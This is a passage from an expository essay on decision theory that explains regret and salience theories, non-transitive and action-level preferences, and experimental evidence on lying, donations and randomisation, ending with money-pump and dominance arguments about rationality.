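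Regret theory is the best-known account of such preferences. In *Regret in Decision Making under Uncertainty* (1982), David Bell explored the idea that expected utility theory seems to fail because money alone doesn't fully describe the outcome. People also care whether another option would have turned out better, and may give up some money to avoid regret. Loomes and Sugden published their own version, *Regret theory*, the same year. So did Peter Fishburn, whose related paper Sugden mentions alongside Bell's in *The history of 'Regret Theory'* (2015).

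An investor may care how two shares move together because holding both is less risky if one tends to rise when the other falls. The investor is choosing between distributions for the whole portfolio, which is consistent with expected utility. In regret theory, by contrast, the person receives only one of the two payments and still cares what the other would have been.

### Six bets on one die

Here are six bets on the same roll of a fair die, with payments in pounds.

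| Roll | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
| b | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 1 |
| c | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 1 | 2 |
| d | 4 | 5 | 6 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| e | 5 | 6 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| f | 6 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |

Every bet pays each amount from £1 to £6 with probability 1/6, so same-distribution indifference implies that they are all equally good. But b pays £1 more than a on five of the six rolls, and £5 less on the other.

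Suppose a person's utility is the number of pounds they win, minus 0.1*d*² if the other bet would have paid £*d* more. Missing out on £1 then costs them 0.1, and missing out on £5 costs 2.5. If they choose between a and b:

- a is worth 3.5 − (5 × 0.1)/6, or about 3.42.
- b is worth 3.5 − 2.5/6, or about 3.08.

They choose a, because one large regret is worse for them than five small ones. If regret grew in proportion to the missed amount, five regrets over £1 would be as bad as one over £5, and they would be indifferent. If it grew less than proportionally, they would choose b.

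If b paid an extra 20p on every roll, the person would still choose a, even though b would then stochastically dominate it, because a would be worth 3.38 and b about 3.32. They would never choose a bet that paid less than the other on every roll, since it would bring less money and all of the regret.

Comparing b with c involves the same six pairs of payments as comparing a with b, but on different rolls. The person therefore prefers b to c, and for the same reason c to d, d to e, e to f, and f to a, so the preferences form a circle. The person also prefers a to c, finds a exactly as good as d, and prefers e to a.

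If offered all six bets at once, this person can't just pick the one that beats all the others, because each bet loses to two others. In *Some implications of a more general form of regret theory*, Loomes and Sugden present a generalised theory that covers choices among more than two actions, and argue that under this theory people with circular preferences are not open to a money pump.

The example needs more than two possible prizes. The coin bet and the die bet from the first section each pay £100 or nothing. The chance that only the coin bet wins is 1/4, the same as the chance that only the die bet wins, so the possible regrets balance. A person who departs from expected utility only because of regret is therefore indifferent between the two bets.

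### From outcomes to pairs of outcomes

The utility function now has to cover pairs of outcomes. Let φ(x, y) measure how much better it is to get x when the other action would have paid y than to get y when the other would have paid x. Then a is at least as good as b exactly when

Σ μ(s)φ(a(s), b(s)) ≥ 0, summed over states,

where μ(s) is the probability of state s. Fishburn calls this skew-symmetric additive utility. "Skew-symmetric" means that φ(x, y) = −φ(y, x), so an advantage for one action is an equal disadvantage for the other, and φ(x, x) is 0.

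To the person betting on the die, an advantage of £*d* is worth *d* + 0.1*d*², where *d* is the extra money and 0.1*d*² is the regret avoided. A £5 advantage is worth 7.5 and a £1 advantage is worth 1.1. The sum for a against b is (7.5 − 5 × 1.1)/6, or about 0.33, which is the difference between 3.42 and 3.08.

In regret theory, φ has a particular form. He (2024), in *Essays in Preferences under Uncertainty*, writes it as

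φ(x, y) = Q(u(x) − u(y)),

where u is an ordinary utility function and Q is an increasing function with Q(−d) = −Q(d). He's example is an insurance policy that costs $20. An accident has a 10% chance and costs a person $100 if they have the policy and $200 if they don't. The policy costs $10 more than it pays back on average. But with u as the number of dollars and Q(d) = d + 0.1d² for positive d, being $80 better off after an accident contributes 0.1 × 720 = 72, and being $20 worse off without one subtracts 0.9 × 60 = 54, so the person buys the policy. Ordinary risk aversion could explain the purchase too, but it couldn't explain a preference for a over b.

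If Q is a straight line, φ(x, y) is just a multiple of u(x) − u(y). The sum over states then splits into two separate sums, and a is at least as good as b exactly when

Σ μ(s)u(a(s)) ≥ Σ μ(s)u(b(s)).

This is expected utility. It no longer matters which payment of a occurs with which payment of b.

A theory can use a function of pairs and still satisfy same-distribution indifference. Fishburn also has such a theory for lotteries, in which the pair (x, y) has weight p(x)q(y), as if a separate draw settled each lottery. When two lotteries have the same distribution, (x, y) and (y, x) have equal weights and cancel, so the lotteries are equally good. Preferences among different lotteries can still go in a circle. Regret theory also makes a and b equally good if they depend on separate dice, so the person prefers a to b only because one roll settles both.

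### Which axiom has to go?

The economist Giacomo Lanzani showed that people can care how results line up while satisfying close relatives of all von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms except transitivity. Lanzani (2019), in *An Axiomatic Approach to Salience Theory*, describes preferences with a set of joint distributions. A joint distribution gives the probability of every pair (x, y), where x is what one action pays and y is what the other pays. It belongs to the set if the person finds the action that pays x at least as good as the other. There are three axioms:

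- *Completeness.* For every joint distribution, the person prefers one of the actions or finds them equally good.
- *Independence.* Suppose a random draw determines which of two joint distributions applies. If the person finds the x-action at least as good under one of them and strictly better under the other, they strictly prefer it before the draw.
- *Continuity.* If the person strictly prefers the x-action, a small enough chance of some other joint distribution does not reverse that preference.

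A person's preferences satisfy these axioms if and only if some skew-symmetric φ represents them in the way described above. This φ is unique up to multiplication by a positive number. We can't add a constant to it, as we could to von Neumann and Morgenstern's u, because zero has to mean that the actions are equally good.

*Correlation Made Simple* (Lanzani, 2023) concludes that a theory must relax the transitivity axiom to allow for these preferences. Adding transitivity to the three axioms leads back to expected utility. Three bets are enough to see why. Let h, m and l be a high, a middle and a low payment, and let the three states be equally likely.

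| | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | h | m | l |
| B | l | h | m |
| C | m | l | h |

The sum for A against B is one third of

φ(h, l) − φ(h, m) − φ(m, l).

The sums for B against C and for C against A are exactly the same. If this number is positive, the person prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. If it is negative, all three preferences are reversed. Only zero avoids a circle, so transitivity requires

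φ(h, l) = φ(h, m) + φ(m, l)

for every three payments. We can then choose any outcome z, define u(x) as φ(x, z), and find that φ(x, y) = u(x) − u(y). Loewenfeld (2024), in *Essays on correlation-sensitivity in economic decision-making*, states this as an equivalence. Given Lanzani's three axioms, a person has transitive preferences exactly when they maximise expected utility, which is also exactly when they don't care how results line up.

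Some models of the utility of gambling drop transitivity to keep stochastic dominance. People who care how an action's results line up with those of the alternative violate both, as the person who refused the extra 20p did.

### When large differences attract attention

Salience theory makes similar predictions for a different reason. In Bordalo, Gennaioli and Shleifer's *Salience Theory of Choice Under Risk* (2010), people pay more attention to payoffs that stand out, and give them more weight than their probabilities justify. Nobody has to feel regret. Lanzani writes one version of the theory as

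φ(x, y) = (x − y)δ^(1/σ(x, y)), where σ(x, y) = |x − y| / |x + y + 1|.

The number σ is the salience of the pair, and δ is between 0 and 1. If δ is 1, every pair has equal weight and the person compares average payments. With a smaller δ, pairs with low salience lose the most weight.

If δ = 0.9, the roll on which a pays £6 and b pays £1 has weight 0.84, so a's advantage of £5 counts as about 4.2. On each of the other five rolls, b pays £1 more than a. The weights of these rolls fall from 0.66, for £1 against £2, to 0.28, for £5 against £6, so b's advantages together count as about 2.2, and this person also chooses a.

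The calculation illustrates two properties of salience. One pair of payments is more salient than another if its range contains the other pair's range, which Lanzani calls ordering. Adding the same amount to both payments makes a pair less salient, which he calls diminishing sensitivity. Lanzani turns each property into a condition on choices. To illustrate the condition for ordering, suppose there are four equally likely states, in which one action pays 4, 3, 1 and 2 and the other pays 1, 2, 3 and 4. The first action is ahead by 3 in the first state and by 1 in the second, and behind by 2 in each of the others. The condition requires a person to consider the first action at least as good as the second. The two actions have the same distribution of payments, so an expected-utility maximiser can meet this condition only by being indifferent between them.

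Diminishing sensitivity is compatible with expected utility, where it amounts to risk aversion about gains. So salience theory differs from expected utility because of ordering.

Regret and salience are hard to tell apart from choices alone, as Lanzani points out, though they differ in psychology and in what they imply about a person's welfare. Loewenfeld cites a proof by Fabian Herweg and Daniel Müller that, for choices between two options, the original regret theory is a special case of salience theory, which is itself a special case of the general form of regret theory.

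### Allais's choices with one ticket or two

Both theories can explain Allais's choices. Suppose the prizes are measured in hundreds of dollars and an advantage of *d* is again worth *d* + 0.1*d*². The table shows the total value of each option's advantages, with each value multiplied by its probability.

| Choice | Total for the option with a $2,500 prize | Total for the option with only a $2,400 prize |
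|---|---|---|
| gamble or a certain $2,400 | 0.36 | 0.82 |
| 33% chance of $2,500 or 34% chance of $2,400, separate draws | 19.18 | 18.59 |
| 33% chance of $2,500 or 34% chance of $2,400, same ticket | 0.36 | 0.82 |

With separate draws, the person takes the certain $2,400 in the first choice and the chance of $2,500 in the second, which is Allais's pattern. The pattern disappears if one ticket determines the outcome of both gambles. The 66 tickets that pay the same in both options then contribute nothing to the comparison, so changing their payment from $2,400 to zero doesn't affect the choice. Under Lanzani's independence axiom, people can ignore a payment that both actions give in the same state. Under von Neumann and Morgenstern's axiom, they can also ignore a payment that both actions give with the same probability but in different states.

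Lanzani reports that very few people reversed their preference in experiments that showed both gambles paying the common prize on the same event. Rank-dependent utility can't explain why people choose differently with separate draws than with a shared ticket, because the probabilities are the same. A pair function can't explain the few reversals that still occur with a shared ticket. To accommodate them, Chew and Zhang weaken the independence axiom in a theory that requires neither transitivity nor completeness.

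### Splitting an event into two columns

Experiments in the 1980s seemed to confirm regret theory. Some, including the one in Loomes and Sugden's *Testing for Regret and Disappointment in Choice under Uncertainty* (1987), tested for regret directly. In a common design, people choose between the same two lotteries twice, and the experimenter changes only which payments occur together. If people's choices change as a result, economists call this a juxtaposition effect.

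In 1993, Chris Starmer and Robert Sugden found another explanation. In one of their tasks, people chose between a 45% chance of 11 and a 55% chance of 7. The two bets never won together in one arrangement, and won together as often as possible in the other.

| | Never win together | | Win together | | |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability | 45% | 55% | 45% | 10% | 45% |
| 45% chance of 11 | 11 | 0 | 11 | 0 | 0 |
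| 55% chance of 7 | 0 | 7 | 7 | 7 | 0 |

Regret theory predicts that the chance of 11 will be more popular when the bets never win together, because a person who rejects it might miss out on 11 and get nothing. But the display changes too, with the prize of 7 in one column when the bets never win together and in two when they do. People tend to give more weight to a prize that appears in more columns, even if its total probability is the same. This event-splitting effect also makes the chance of 7 more popular when the bets win together.

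An experimenter can separate the two explanations by splitting the 55% column into columns of 45% and 10%, so that both arrangements have three columns with the same probabilities. When Starmer and Sugden controlled for event-splitting, the juxtaposition effect was much weaker and no longer statistically significant. They still saw a tendency in the predicted direction and thought it might be clearer in other tasks.

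The null result is weak evidence that people don't care how results line up, because someone can care and still make the same choice in both arrangements. The person who values an advantage of *d* at *d* + 0.1*d*² would choose the chance of 11 in both, because its higher average payout outweighs the difference in regret. Someone who valued the advantage at *d*³ would switch to the chance of 7 when the bets win together.

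The same problem affected later tests of salience theory. In *Salience or event-splitting*, Loewenfeld and Jiakun Zheng repeated two kinds of experiment that had seemed to support the theory, both with and without controlling for the number of columns. One used Allais's choices, and the other used pairs of lotteries with the same average and variance but opposite skewness. In the Allais experiment, they found the earlier pattern only when the number of columns changed. They did not reproduce the skewness result at all. With the number of columns controlled, neither experiment consistently supported salience theory.

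Other researchers looked for circular preferences. In a 1991 experiment by Loomes, Starmer and Sugden, people compared a 60% chance of 8, a 30% chance of 18 and a certain 4. Regret theory allows them to prefer the chance of 8 to the chance of 18, the chance of 18 to the certain 4, and the certain 4 to the chance of 8, but rules out the opposite circle. The predicted circles seemed more common than the opposite ones, but later researchers attributed them to random errors. In 2015, Aurélien Baillon and colleagues measured each participant's regret and designed choices that should have produced circles for that person. They found no systematic circles, although simulations suggested the experiment would almost certainly have detected them.

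The measurements indicated that most participants gave extra weight to large differences. However, the method builds each question from the previous answer, so participants can gain by exaggerating. In 2023, another team failed to reproduce the finding with online workers.

### Asking about bets with the same distribution

Choices like the one between a and b are a more sensitive test because the two distributions are the same, so even a slight concern about how results line up should determine the choice. *Uncovering Correlation Sensitivity in Decision Making Under Risk* (Loewenfeld and Zheng, 2025) reports an experiment with this design on over 900 people in China. One of the tasks is the die example with different amounts. Both options pay 3, 21, 39, 57, 75 or 93 units with equal probability, and one pays 90 more than the other in one state and 18 less in the other five.

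Regret theory and salience theory both predict that people will choose the option with the single large advantage, but in all three experiments, people chose it less than half the time.

| Experiment | People | Choices of the option with the large advantage |
|---|---|---|
| students in Beijing | 289 | 48.1% |
| online, first experiment | 145 | 45.1% |
| online, second experiment, standard display | 158 | 39.0% |

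The difference from 50% was statistically significant in both online experiments but not among the students. Even 39% is a small effect by the usual standards. The effect did not depend on whether people learned the result immediately after each choice. But by the end everyone had learned the result of any choice that counted for payment, so they may have anticipated regret in either case.

Some people acted on the preference even when it cost them money. In other tasks in the second online experiment, one option paid up to 18% more on average and stochastically dominated the other. With the standard display, people chose the dominated option 15% of the time when it paid much more in a single state, and 27% when it paid more in most states.

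People differed widely, which the average does not show. In a statistical analysis of all 467 people in the second online experiment, about 49% were indifferent to how results lined up and nearly always chose the dominant option when there was one. About 17% strongly preferred the option that was ahead in most states, and chose it about two thirds of the time even when it was dominated. Another 21% weakly preferred it, and 13% seemed to choose at random. No group gave extra weight to large differences between the options' results.

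Loewenfeld and Zheng also tested whether people were responding to the payments or only to how the table displayed them. In one version, the two options paid the same amount in every state, but each column of the table put unequal amounts next to each other. People chose the option that appeared to have the large advantage 46.1% of the time. In another version, each column showed two equal amounts, and people had to look across columns to see what the options paid in the same state. They chose the option with the large advantage 43.3% of the time. Both rates were significantly below 50%, so the display accounts for some of the effect. But 22% of people showed the strong preference when they had to look across columns, compared with 9% when only the table differed, which suggests that some people do care what the other option would have paid.

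He reached a more favourable conclusion about regret and salience in an online experiment with 800 people. One part varied the payments to test regret theory, and another varied the probabilities to test whether people give a large difference more weight than the smaller differences that make it up. The average results supported both theories, but each main prediction failed for between 39% and 72% of participants. The two studies therefore lead to different conclusions about the average person, though neither found a pattern that fits nearly everyone.

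The people who chose to be ahead in most states may have a function φ that grows less than proportionally, or they may follow a simpler rule of picking whichever option is more likely to pay more. Both explanations imply a preference for b over a. They predict different choices if one option is ahead by £1 with probability 51% and behind by £5 with probability 49%. The simpler rule favours that option, but someone whose φ takes the square root of each difference would reject it, since 0.49 × √5 is about 1.10, which is more than 0.51 × √1 = 0.51. In October 2024, Loewenfeld and Zheng ran a laboratory experiment with students to find out which explanation is right.

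## Do people care about the act apart from its outcomes?

Someone who turns down a chance to gain by lying may object to the lie itself, which would be an action-level preference. They may instead care about an outcome the experimenter didn't record, such as being thought honest, or they may have misunderstood the choice. All three explanations predict the same refusal, so an experiment is evidence of action-level preferences only if it is designed so that they predict different choices.

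### Decisions that may never take effect

Chen and Schonger (2022), in *Social preferences or sacred values?*, asked people to decide how much of a sum of money to give to charity. The experimenters carried out the decision with probability π. Otherwise the charity got a fixed amount regardless of the decision. People who care only about outcomes should give the same amount whatever π is.

To see why, let x be the outcome of giving 5 francs, y the outcome of giving 8, and z the fixed outcome. The person is choosing between two lotteries:

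πx + (1 − π)z and πy + (1 − π)z.

Independence implies that the first is at least as good as the second exactly when x is at least as good as y, regardless of π.

The same prediction follows from a weaker assumption. Chen and Schonger's *Supplementary Materials for Social preferences or sacred values?* (2022) contains a proof that uses only stochastic dominance and a complete, transitive ranking of lotteries. Suppose the person strictly prefers giving 5 at some value of π. Then x must be better than y, because otherwise giving 8 would only replace x with something at least as good. And if x is better than y, giving 5 is better at every other π above zero. So the prediction also holds for rank-dependent maximisers who make Allais's choices. It also holds for people who want the charity to think well of them, since the charity can learn of a decision only if it takes effect.

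People who always put duty first should ignore π too. If they think they must give 8 francs, they write down 8 whatever the odds. The amount changes only for people who weigh duty against outcomes. Suppose someone with 20 francs thinks they ought to give 8, and deciding to give a smaller amount *d* bothers them as much as losing (8 − *d*)²/8 francs, even if the decision never takes effect. Otherwise they care only about the money they keep. Giving slightly more costs them π per franc on average and reduces the discomfort by (8 − *d*)/4 per franc. These are equal when

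*d* = 8 − 4π.

This person gives 4.25 francs if π is 15/16 and 7.25 francs if it is 3/16. Their preferences have the form u(x) + c(a), where c(a) is the disutility of decision a.

### What people wrote in the envelopes

In Zurich, 264 people decided how much of 20 francs (10 in one session) to give to Doctors Without Borders. They wrote the amount on a sheet of paper and sealed it in an envelope. The experimenters then spun a numbered wheel in public and, depending on the result, opened the envelope or shredded it. Each person knew in advance whether the chance of opening was 3/16 or 15/16, and whether the charity would get nothing or the full sum if the envelope went into the shredder. Only 71 envelopes survived, and these are the average donations in them:

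| If shredded, the charity gets | 15/16 chance of taking effect | 3/16 chance of taking effect |
|---|---|---|
| nothing | 28% | 40% |
| the full sum | 20% | 34% |
| both groups together | 25% | 38% |

The evidence is modest because there were so few envelopes. The effect of the probability was significant at the 5% level in a comparison of medians, but only at the 10% level in a regression. Chen and Schonger also ran an online experiment in which 902 people divided 50 cents between themselves and the Red Cross. People donated an average of 18% of the money when their decision was sure to take effect, and 27% when it had a 1% chance of taking effect. That difference was significant at the 5% level, but the probability explained less than 1% of the variation in donations.

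One outcome-based explanation is that people aim for the charity to get a certain amount on average. When their decision was unlikely to count, they would then give more if the charity otherwise got nothing, but less if it otherwise got everything. Donations rose in both cases, so this can't be the main explanation. However, people in Zurich gave less when shredding meant a full donation. Neither a pure concern for outcomes nor the fixed cost in the example predicts this, because neither depends on what the charity gets when a decision is shredded. Some people may therefore have cared about both the charity's expected total and what they wrote.

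The shredder also rules out reputation as a motive, since nobody could read a destroyed decision, but in the online experiment the experimenters saw every decision. Chen and Schonger expected this to weaken the effect of the probability, π. But wanting to look generous to the experimenters could produce the same pattern as duty, because giving looks generous whether or not the decision takes effect, while its expected cost falls as π falls.

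Self-image is harder to rule out, because people who write down 8 francs know they did so even if the paper is destroyed a minute later. Chen and Schonger distinguish self-image from duty but do not test which one motivates people.

People might also think less carefully about a decision that will probably never count. If they split the money evenly or choose at random, the average donation rises towards 50%. This would explain the whole difference in Zurich only if about half the people with the lower probability did it. Those people spent roughly as long on the decision as the others, which is evidence against that explanation. Carelessness is more plausible online, where someone whose decision had a 1% chance of taking effect could give away the full 50 cents at an expected cost of half a cent.

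### Reporting a die roll

The largest body of evidence concerns lying. *Preferences for Truth-telling* (Abeler, Nosenzo and Raymond, 2016) combined 90 studies with more than 44,000 participants in 47 countries. In a typical study, people roll a die in private and report the number, and higher numbers pay more. Nobody can tell whether a particular person lied, but researchers can compare a group's reports with the results expected from a fair die.

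If people cared only about money, they would all report the highest-paying number. When payments range from nothing to $1, an honest group would earn an average of 50 cents. Actual participants earn about 62 cents, so they forgo roughly three-quarters of what they could gain by lying. Inexperience doesn't seem to be the reason, since people who reported repeatedly, up to 50 times, claimed less on average.

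They could still be protecting their reputation. Someone who reports a six looks more suspicious than someone who reports a two, even if nobody can prove a lie. Abeler and colleagues tested this and other explanations in new experiments with more than 1,600 people.

In one experiment, people drew a high-paying or low-paying result from an urn and reported which one they had drawn. When 10% of draws were high-paying, 55% of people reported the low result, compared with an expected 90%. When 60% were high-paying, 13% reported the low result, compared with an expected 40%. If nobody lied to get less money, the share of low draws that people misreported rose from 39% to about 68%. This is what we would expect if people cared about their reputation, because a high report is less suspicious when high draws are common. If people had only a fixed aversion to lying, that share would not depend on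 the odds of the draw.

Another experiment varied whether the experimenters could find out what people had drawn. Each person found an envelope with ten £1 coins on their desk and could take as many coins as the number they had drawn. For 133 people, a computer made the draw, so the experimenters could later compare it with the coins missing from each desk, though they didn't know who had sat there. These people claimed significantly less than 155 others whose draws the experimenters couldn't find out. None of the 133 took fewer coins than they were entitled to, which is further evidence against random mistakes.

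A third experiment changed people's beliefs about others' reports by more than 20 percentage points, but people's own reports hardly changed, so imitation doesn't seem to explain the results.

A concern for reputation alone doesn't fit the results either, since it usually implies that everyone will make the same report. Of the models that Abeler and colleagues considered, only two survived, and both combine a dislike of lying with a dislike of looking like a liar. They illustrate one of them with a die that pays from 1 to 6. The value of reporting r is

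r − 3 (if the report is a lie) − θΛ(r),

where Λ(r) is the share of people reporting r who are lying. The number θ measures how much a person minds suspicion, and varies evenly between 0 and 12 across people.

In equilibrium, 37% of people who report a six and 15% of those who report a five are lying. Take someone with θ = 6 who rolls a one:

- Reporting a six gains 5 and costs 3 + 6 × 0.37, or about 5.2.
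- Reporting a five gains 4 and costs 3 + 6 × 0.15 = 3.9.

So this person claims a five. With only the fixed cost of 3, nobody would falsely claim a five, because a false six costs the same and pays more. In the real data, people report both fives and sixes too often. The predicted shares of reports, from 7% for a one to 27% for a six, are close to those in the combined studies.

The fixed cost of 3 is the part that might reflect a preference about the act itself. But Abeler and colleagues note that a cost of lying could come from morality, religion, social norms or self-image. Making draws observable can separate a preference for being honest from a preference for being seen as honest. It can't separate a dislike of lying from a dislike of thinking of oneself as a liar, because people know what they rolled whether or not anyone else can see it.

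If a person's self-image depends only on what they did, "£10 and I lied" is just the outcome "£10" enlarged to include the act. Self-image would be a separate outcome only if it could change while the action stayed the same, for example if the person forgot the lie.

### The right to decide

People may want to make a decision themselves even if someone else would decide equally well. *The Intrinsic Value of Decision Rights* (Bartling, Fehr and Herz, 2014) introduced a way to measure this preference. One person can keep control of a project or hand it to another person, whose effort then affects the chance of success. The first person states the lowest effort by the other person for which they would hand over control. At that level of effort, they find the lottery from keeping control and the lottery from giving it up equally good.

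The same person later values both lotteries with no decision attached. If only the distribution matters, the two values should be equal. If the person instead values the lottery from keeping control at £10 and the lottery from giving it up at £12, they needed an extra £2 to give up control.

Bartling and colleagues found that a large majority of people valued the right to decide beyond its practical benefit. Their method tests same-distribution indifference more directly than the lying experiments do, because it compares how people value the same lotteries with and without the act of deciding. Better odds can't explain the difference, since the valuations without that act already reflect the odds.

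A hidden outcome could still explain the apparent taste for control. For example, people might expect to feel worse about a failure if someone else caused it. People could also make mistakes, because the two valuations come from different kinds of question. Random errors would tend to cancel out across people, but a habit of asking for too much when giving something up would look like a taste for control.

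### Paying for a coin toss

In *Stochastic Choice and Preferences for Randomization*, Agranov and Ortoleva (2015) studied people who seem to want chance to decide for them. They gave 80 students at the University of California, Los Angeles, a series of choices between two lotteries. In one part, each question appeared three times in a row, and the students knew that it would. Even so, 71% changed their answer at least once.

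They did this almost only when neither lottery was clearly better. In one such question, the first lottery paid 38 tokens with probability 3/4 and 77 with probability 1/4, and the second paid 16 or 94 with equal probability. Twenty tokens were worth $1.

For some questions, students could also pay one token, or 5 cents, to have a simulated coin toss choose the lottery, and 29% did so at least once. An expected-utility maximiser never would, since the toss is worth the average of the two lotteries, minus the fee.

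Mistakes explain only a little of this. Paying for the toss is clearly an error when one lottery stochastically dominates the other, and 4% of students paid in those questions, compared with 24% in the hard ones. Among students who changed their answers to consecutive questions, 79% said they did so on purpose. *Beyond Noise* (Manghi, Di Cagno and Coricelli, 2025) replicated this switching and found that neither task difficulty nor mental load could explain it. The switching was related to conflicts between noticeable features of the lotteries, such as the probabilities of extreme outcomes.

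But deliberate randomisation need not be an action-level preference. Tossing a coin between the two lotteries above gives the following distribution, before the fee:

| Tokens | 16 | 38 | 77 | 94 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability | 25% | 37.5% | 12.5% | 25% |

Someone who violates independence may prefer this distribution to both original lotteries. Agranov and Ortoleva describe a model by Simone Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues in which a person is unsure how cautious to be. For each of several utility functions, the person finds the sure sum that is as good as the lottery, then values the lottery at the lowest of these sums. If each lottery has a low value under a different function, a mixture can be better than both. Like Machina's mother, the person cares only about the odds of each outcome. The students who changed their answers were more likely to make Allais's choices, which fits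 this explanation.

Other people may choose the coin toss to avoid responsibility for the choice. Nadja Dwenger and colleagues found that between 15% and 53% of people chose lotteries between allocations, and the researchers discuss an aversion to responsibility as the reason. To separate this from hedging, an experimenter could offer the distribution in the table as a single lottery, with no coin toss. People who are hedging should want this lottery as much as the toss, if they reduce compound lotteries, but people who want to avoid responsibility should want it less, because they would still have to choose a lottery themselves. Agranov and Ortoleva's experiment did not include that option.

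A 2008 paper by Kfir Eliaz and Guillaume Fréchette reports a more direct test. People could pay to exchange a lottery that paid out in only one state for one that paid out in more states but had the same overall distribution of money. A significant fraction did. No preference over distributions of money can explain this, so these people either cared about which states paid out or wrongly thought that spreading the prize across states made them safer.

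### How large are the costs, and are they fixed?

The preferences range from small to very large relative to the money at stake. The coin toss cost 5 cents, about 2% of the average payout of the lotteries in the example. That is a lower limit on what the students would have paid, because the fee never varied. In the die experiments, people gave up about 38 cents of each dollar they could have had, though partly to protect their reputation. In the calibrated model, the cost of lying itself is 3, or 60% of the difference between the highest and lowest payments.

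A fixed penalty c(a) explains why people in Chen and Schonger's test give more as the chance of having to pay falls. No outcome-only theory that respects stochastic dominance can explain this. But a fixed penalty should also matter less as the stakes rise, and the lying experiments don't show this.

Suppose the die pays from 10 to 60 instead of from 1 to 6, and the costs in the calibrated model stay the same. Lying would still cost at most 3 + 12 = 15. Anyone who rolls a four or less could gain at least 20 by claiming a six, so they would all lie. In the real studies, the maximum gain from lying ranged from a few cents to $50, yet people's behaviour hardly changed. Abeler and colleagues measured reports on a scale where 0 is the average honest report and 1 means that everyone claims the maximum. An extra dollar at stake raised reports by 0.003 when they compared treatments within studies,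 and lowered reports by 0.005 when they compared different studies.

The donation experiments support the same conclusion, though less reliably. The person in the earlier example, who roughly matches the average donations in Zurich, would be as bothered by giving nothing as by losing 8 of their 20 francs. Fitting the same kind of formula to the online averages implies that giving nothing would bother people as much as losing about 22 of their 50 cents. The amounts are very different, but they are similar shares of what people had to divide. The comparison involves different people and charities, and it extrapolates to a donation of zero.

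One explanation is that a lie for $50 feels worse than a lie for $1, in which case we need the general function u(a, x). Alternatively, each person may have a fixed cost of lying, but for most people it is either close to zero or more than $50, so raising the prize within that range would change few decisions. To find out which is true, experimenters would need to offer the same people a wide range of prizes for the same lie and see at what prize each person starts to lie. Under either explanation, a single fixed cost estimated from the average person at one level of stakes would overpredict lying at much higher stakes.

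## Is it irrational to prefer one of two actions with the same distribution?

Some people give up money to avoid lying or to make a decision themselves. We can usually see why, and few of us would call them irrational. A person who pays £1 to have the coin bet instead of the die bet is harder to understand. Critics might say that this person pays for nothing, picks a dominated option or makes plans they won't keep. These charges rest on different assumptions.

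### Harsanyi on process and outcome

In 1978, Harsanyi argued that the postulates behind expected utility, including probabilistic equivalence, are "absolutely inescapable criteria of rationality for policy decisions". The claim is most convincing when someone decides on behalf of others. If two flood barriers are equally likely to hold, a minister shouldn't spend extra public money on one just because its risks come from the tides and the other's from the rain. But the people affected by a policy may care about the process too. Two patients with equal chances of getting a kidney might accept a coin toss, yet object if the kidney went to whichever patient the surgeon happened to meet first.

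In *Von Neumann-Morgenstern Utilities, Risk Taking, and Welfare*, Harsanyi (1987) separates outcome utility, the value of the results, from process utility, the value of how they come about. He thought people had often misinterpreted von Neumann and Morgenstern's utility function by forgetting that it leaves out the utility of gambling itself. In a 1993 paper that Le Menestrel discusses, he argued that the function must leave out process utility to be cardinal, that is, for ratios between differences in utility to be meaningful.

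In the casino example, the analyst got u(£40) wrong by ignoring the person's dislike of casinos. Comparing casino gambles only with each other gave the right value and a cardinal u, even though the person still disliked casinos. So Harsanyi's argument is a reason to keep process utility out of u, but it doesn't show that people should have no process preferences.

Even when process utility plays no part, u may not measure how strongly a person wants each outcome, as Fishburn's illustration shows. Sen and John Weymark similarly objected that Harsanyi, in his case for utilitarianism, had never connected von Neumann-Morgenstern utility with well-being. Greaves, in *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism*, defends him by denying that "well-being" has a precise quantitative meaning of its own.

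In *Utilities, Preferences, and Substantive Goods*, Harsanyi calls a preference mistaken if it disagrees with the person's informed preferences, which are those they would have if they knew all the relevant facts and made full use of them. Apart from morality, he accepts no other standard. If a gifted young man chooses history over mathematics, an observer may say that he has misjudged his talents or his chances of a job, but not that mathematics is intrinsically more valuable. By this test, someone who prefers the coin bet is mistaken if they prefer it because they think its odds are better, but not if they know the odds are equal.

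Harsanyi also thought that people can come to value an activity for its own sake, like an engineering student who learns mathematics as a tool and then becomes interested in it. He excluded spurious preferences, such as a compulsion to wash one's hands, and held that the more pointless behaviour looks, the more likely it is to come from a psychological disturbance. He might therefore have suspected someone who spent large sums on coin tosses and couldn't say why, but that suspicion wouldn't extend to a dislike of lying. According to Le Menestrel, Harsanyi saw a need for a formal theory that covers process utility, so he seems to have been marking the limits of expected utility theory more than those of rational preference.

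### Losing money without going in a circle

The blog post *Why you must maximize expected utility* repeats a common argument for the axioms, which is that someone who violates one can become a money pump, willingly making trades that bring them back to where they started but with less money.

Suppose a person has the die bet and considers the coin bet worth £1.50 more. They pay a trader £1 to swap the die bet for the coin bet. To charge them again, the trader must first get them to take the die bet back, and they will do that only if paid at least £1.50. The trader would lose at least 50p over the two swaps.

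The same is true of any stable and transitive preference. Let V(x, m) be the value to the person of holding bet x and m pounds. They never accept a trade that lowers V. A pump would have to leave them with the same bet and £1 less, taking them from V(x, m) to the lower V(x, m − 1), so at least one of the trades must lower V, and they would refuse it. A pump works only if a person's preferences go in a circle or change between trades. For example, someone who always wanted whichever bet they didn't have would pay £1 for the coin, then £1 for the die, then £1 for the coin again.

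The person who prefers coins can still lose money repeatedly. If someone gives them a new die bet every day and charges £1 to exchange it for a coin bet, after 100 days they will have, on average, £100 less than a person who doesn't care which bet they have. But someone who spends an extra £1 a day on better coffee will also have £100 less. We would call that a waste only if the better coffee were worth less than £1 a day to them. To say the same about the coin, we have to assume that having the coin bet instead of the die bet is worth nothing to the person, which is what the argument was supposed to show.

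### Dominated in money, or not dominated at all

After paying the £1 fee, the person has an even chance of gaining £99 or losing £1. As a lottery over money, this is stochastically dominated by the die bet. The payments in each state are as follows:

| | heads, even | heads, odd | tails, even | tails, odd |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| coin bet, less £1 | £99 | £99 | −£1 | −£1 |
| die bet | £100 | £0 | £100 | £0 |

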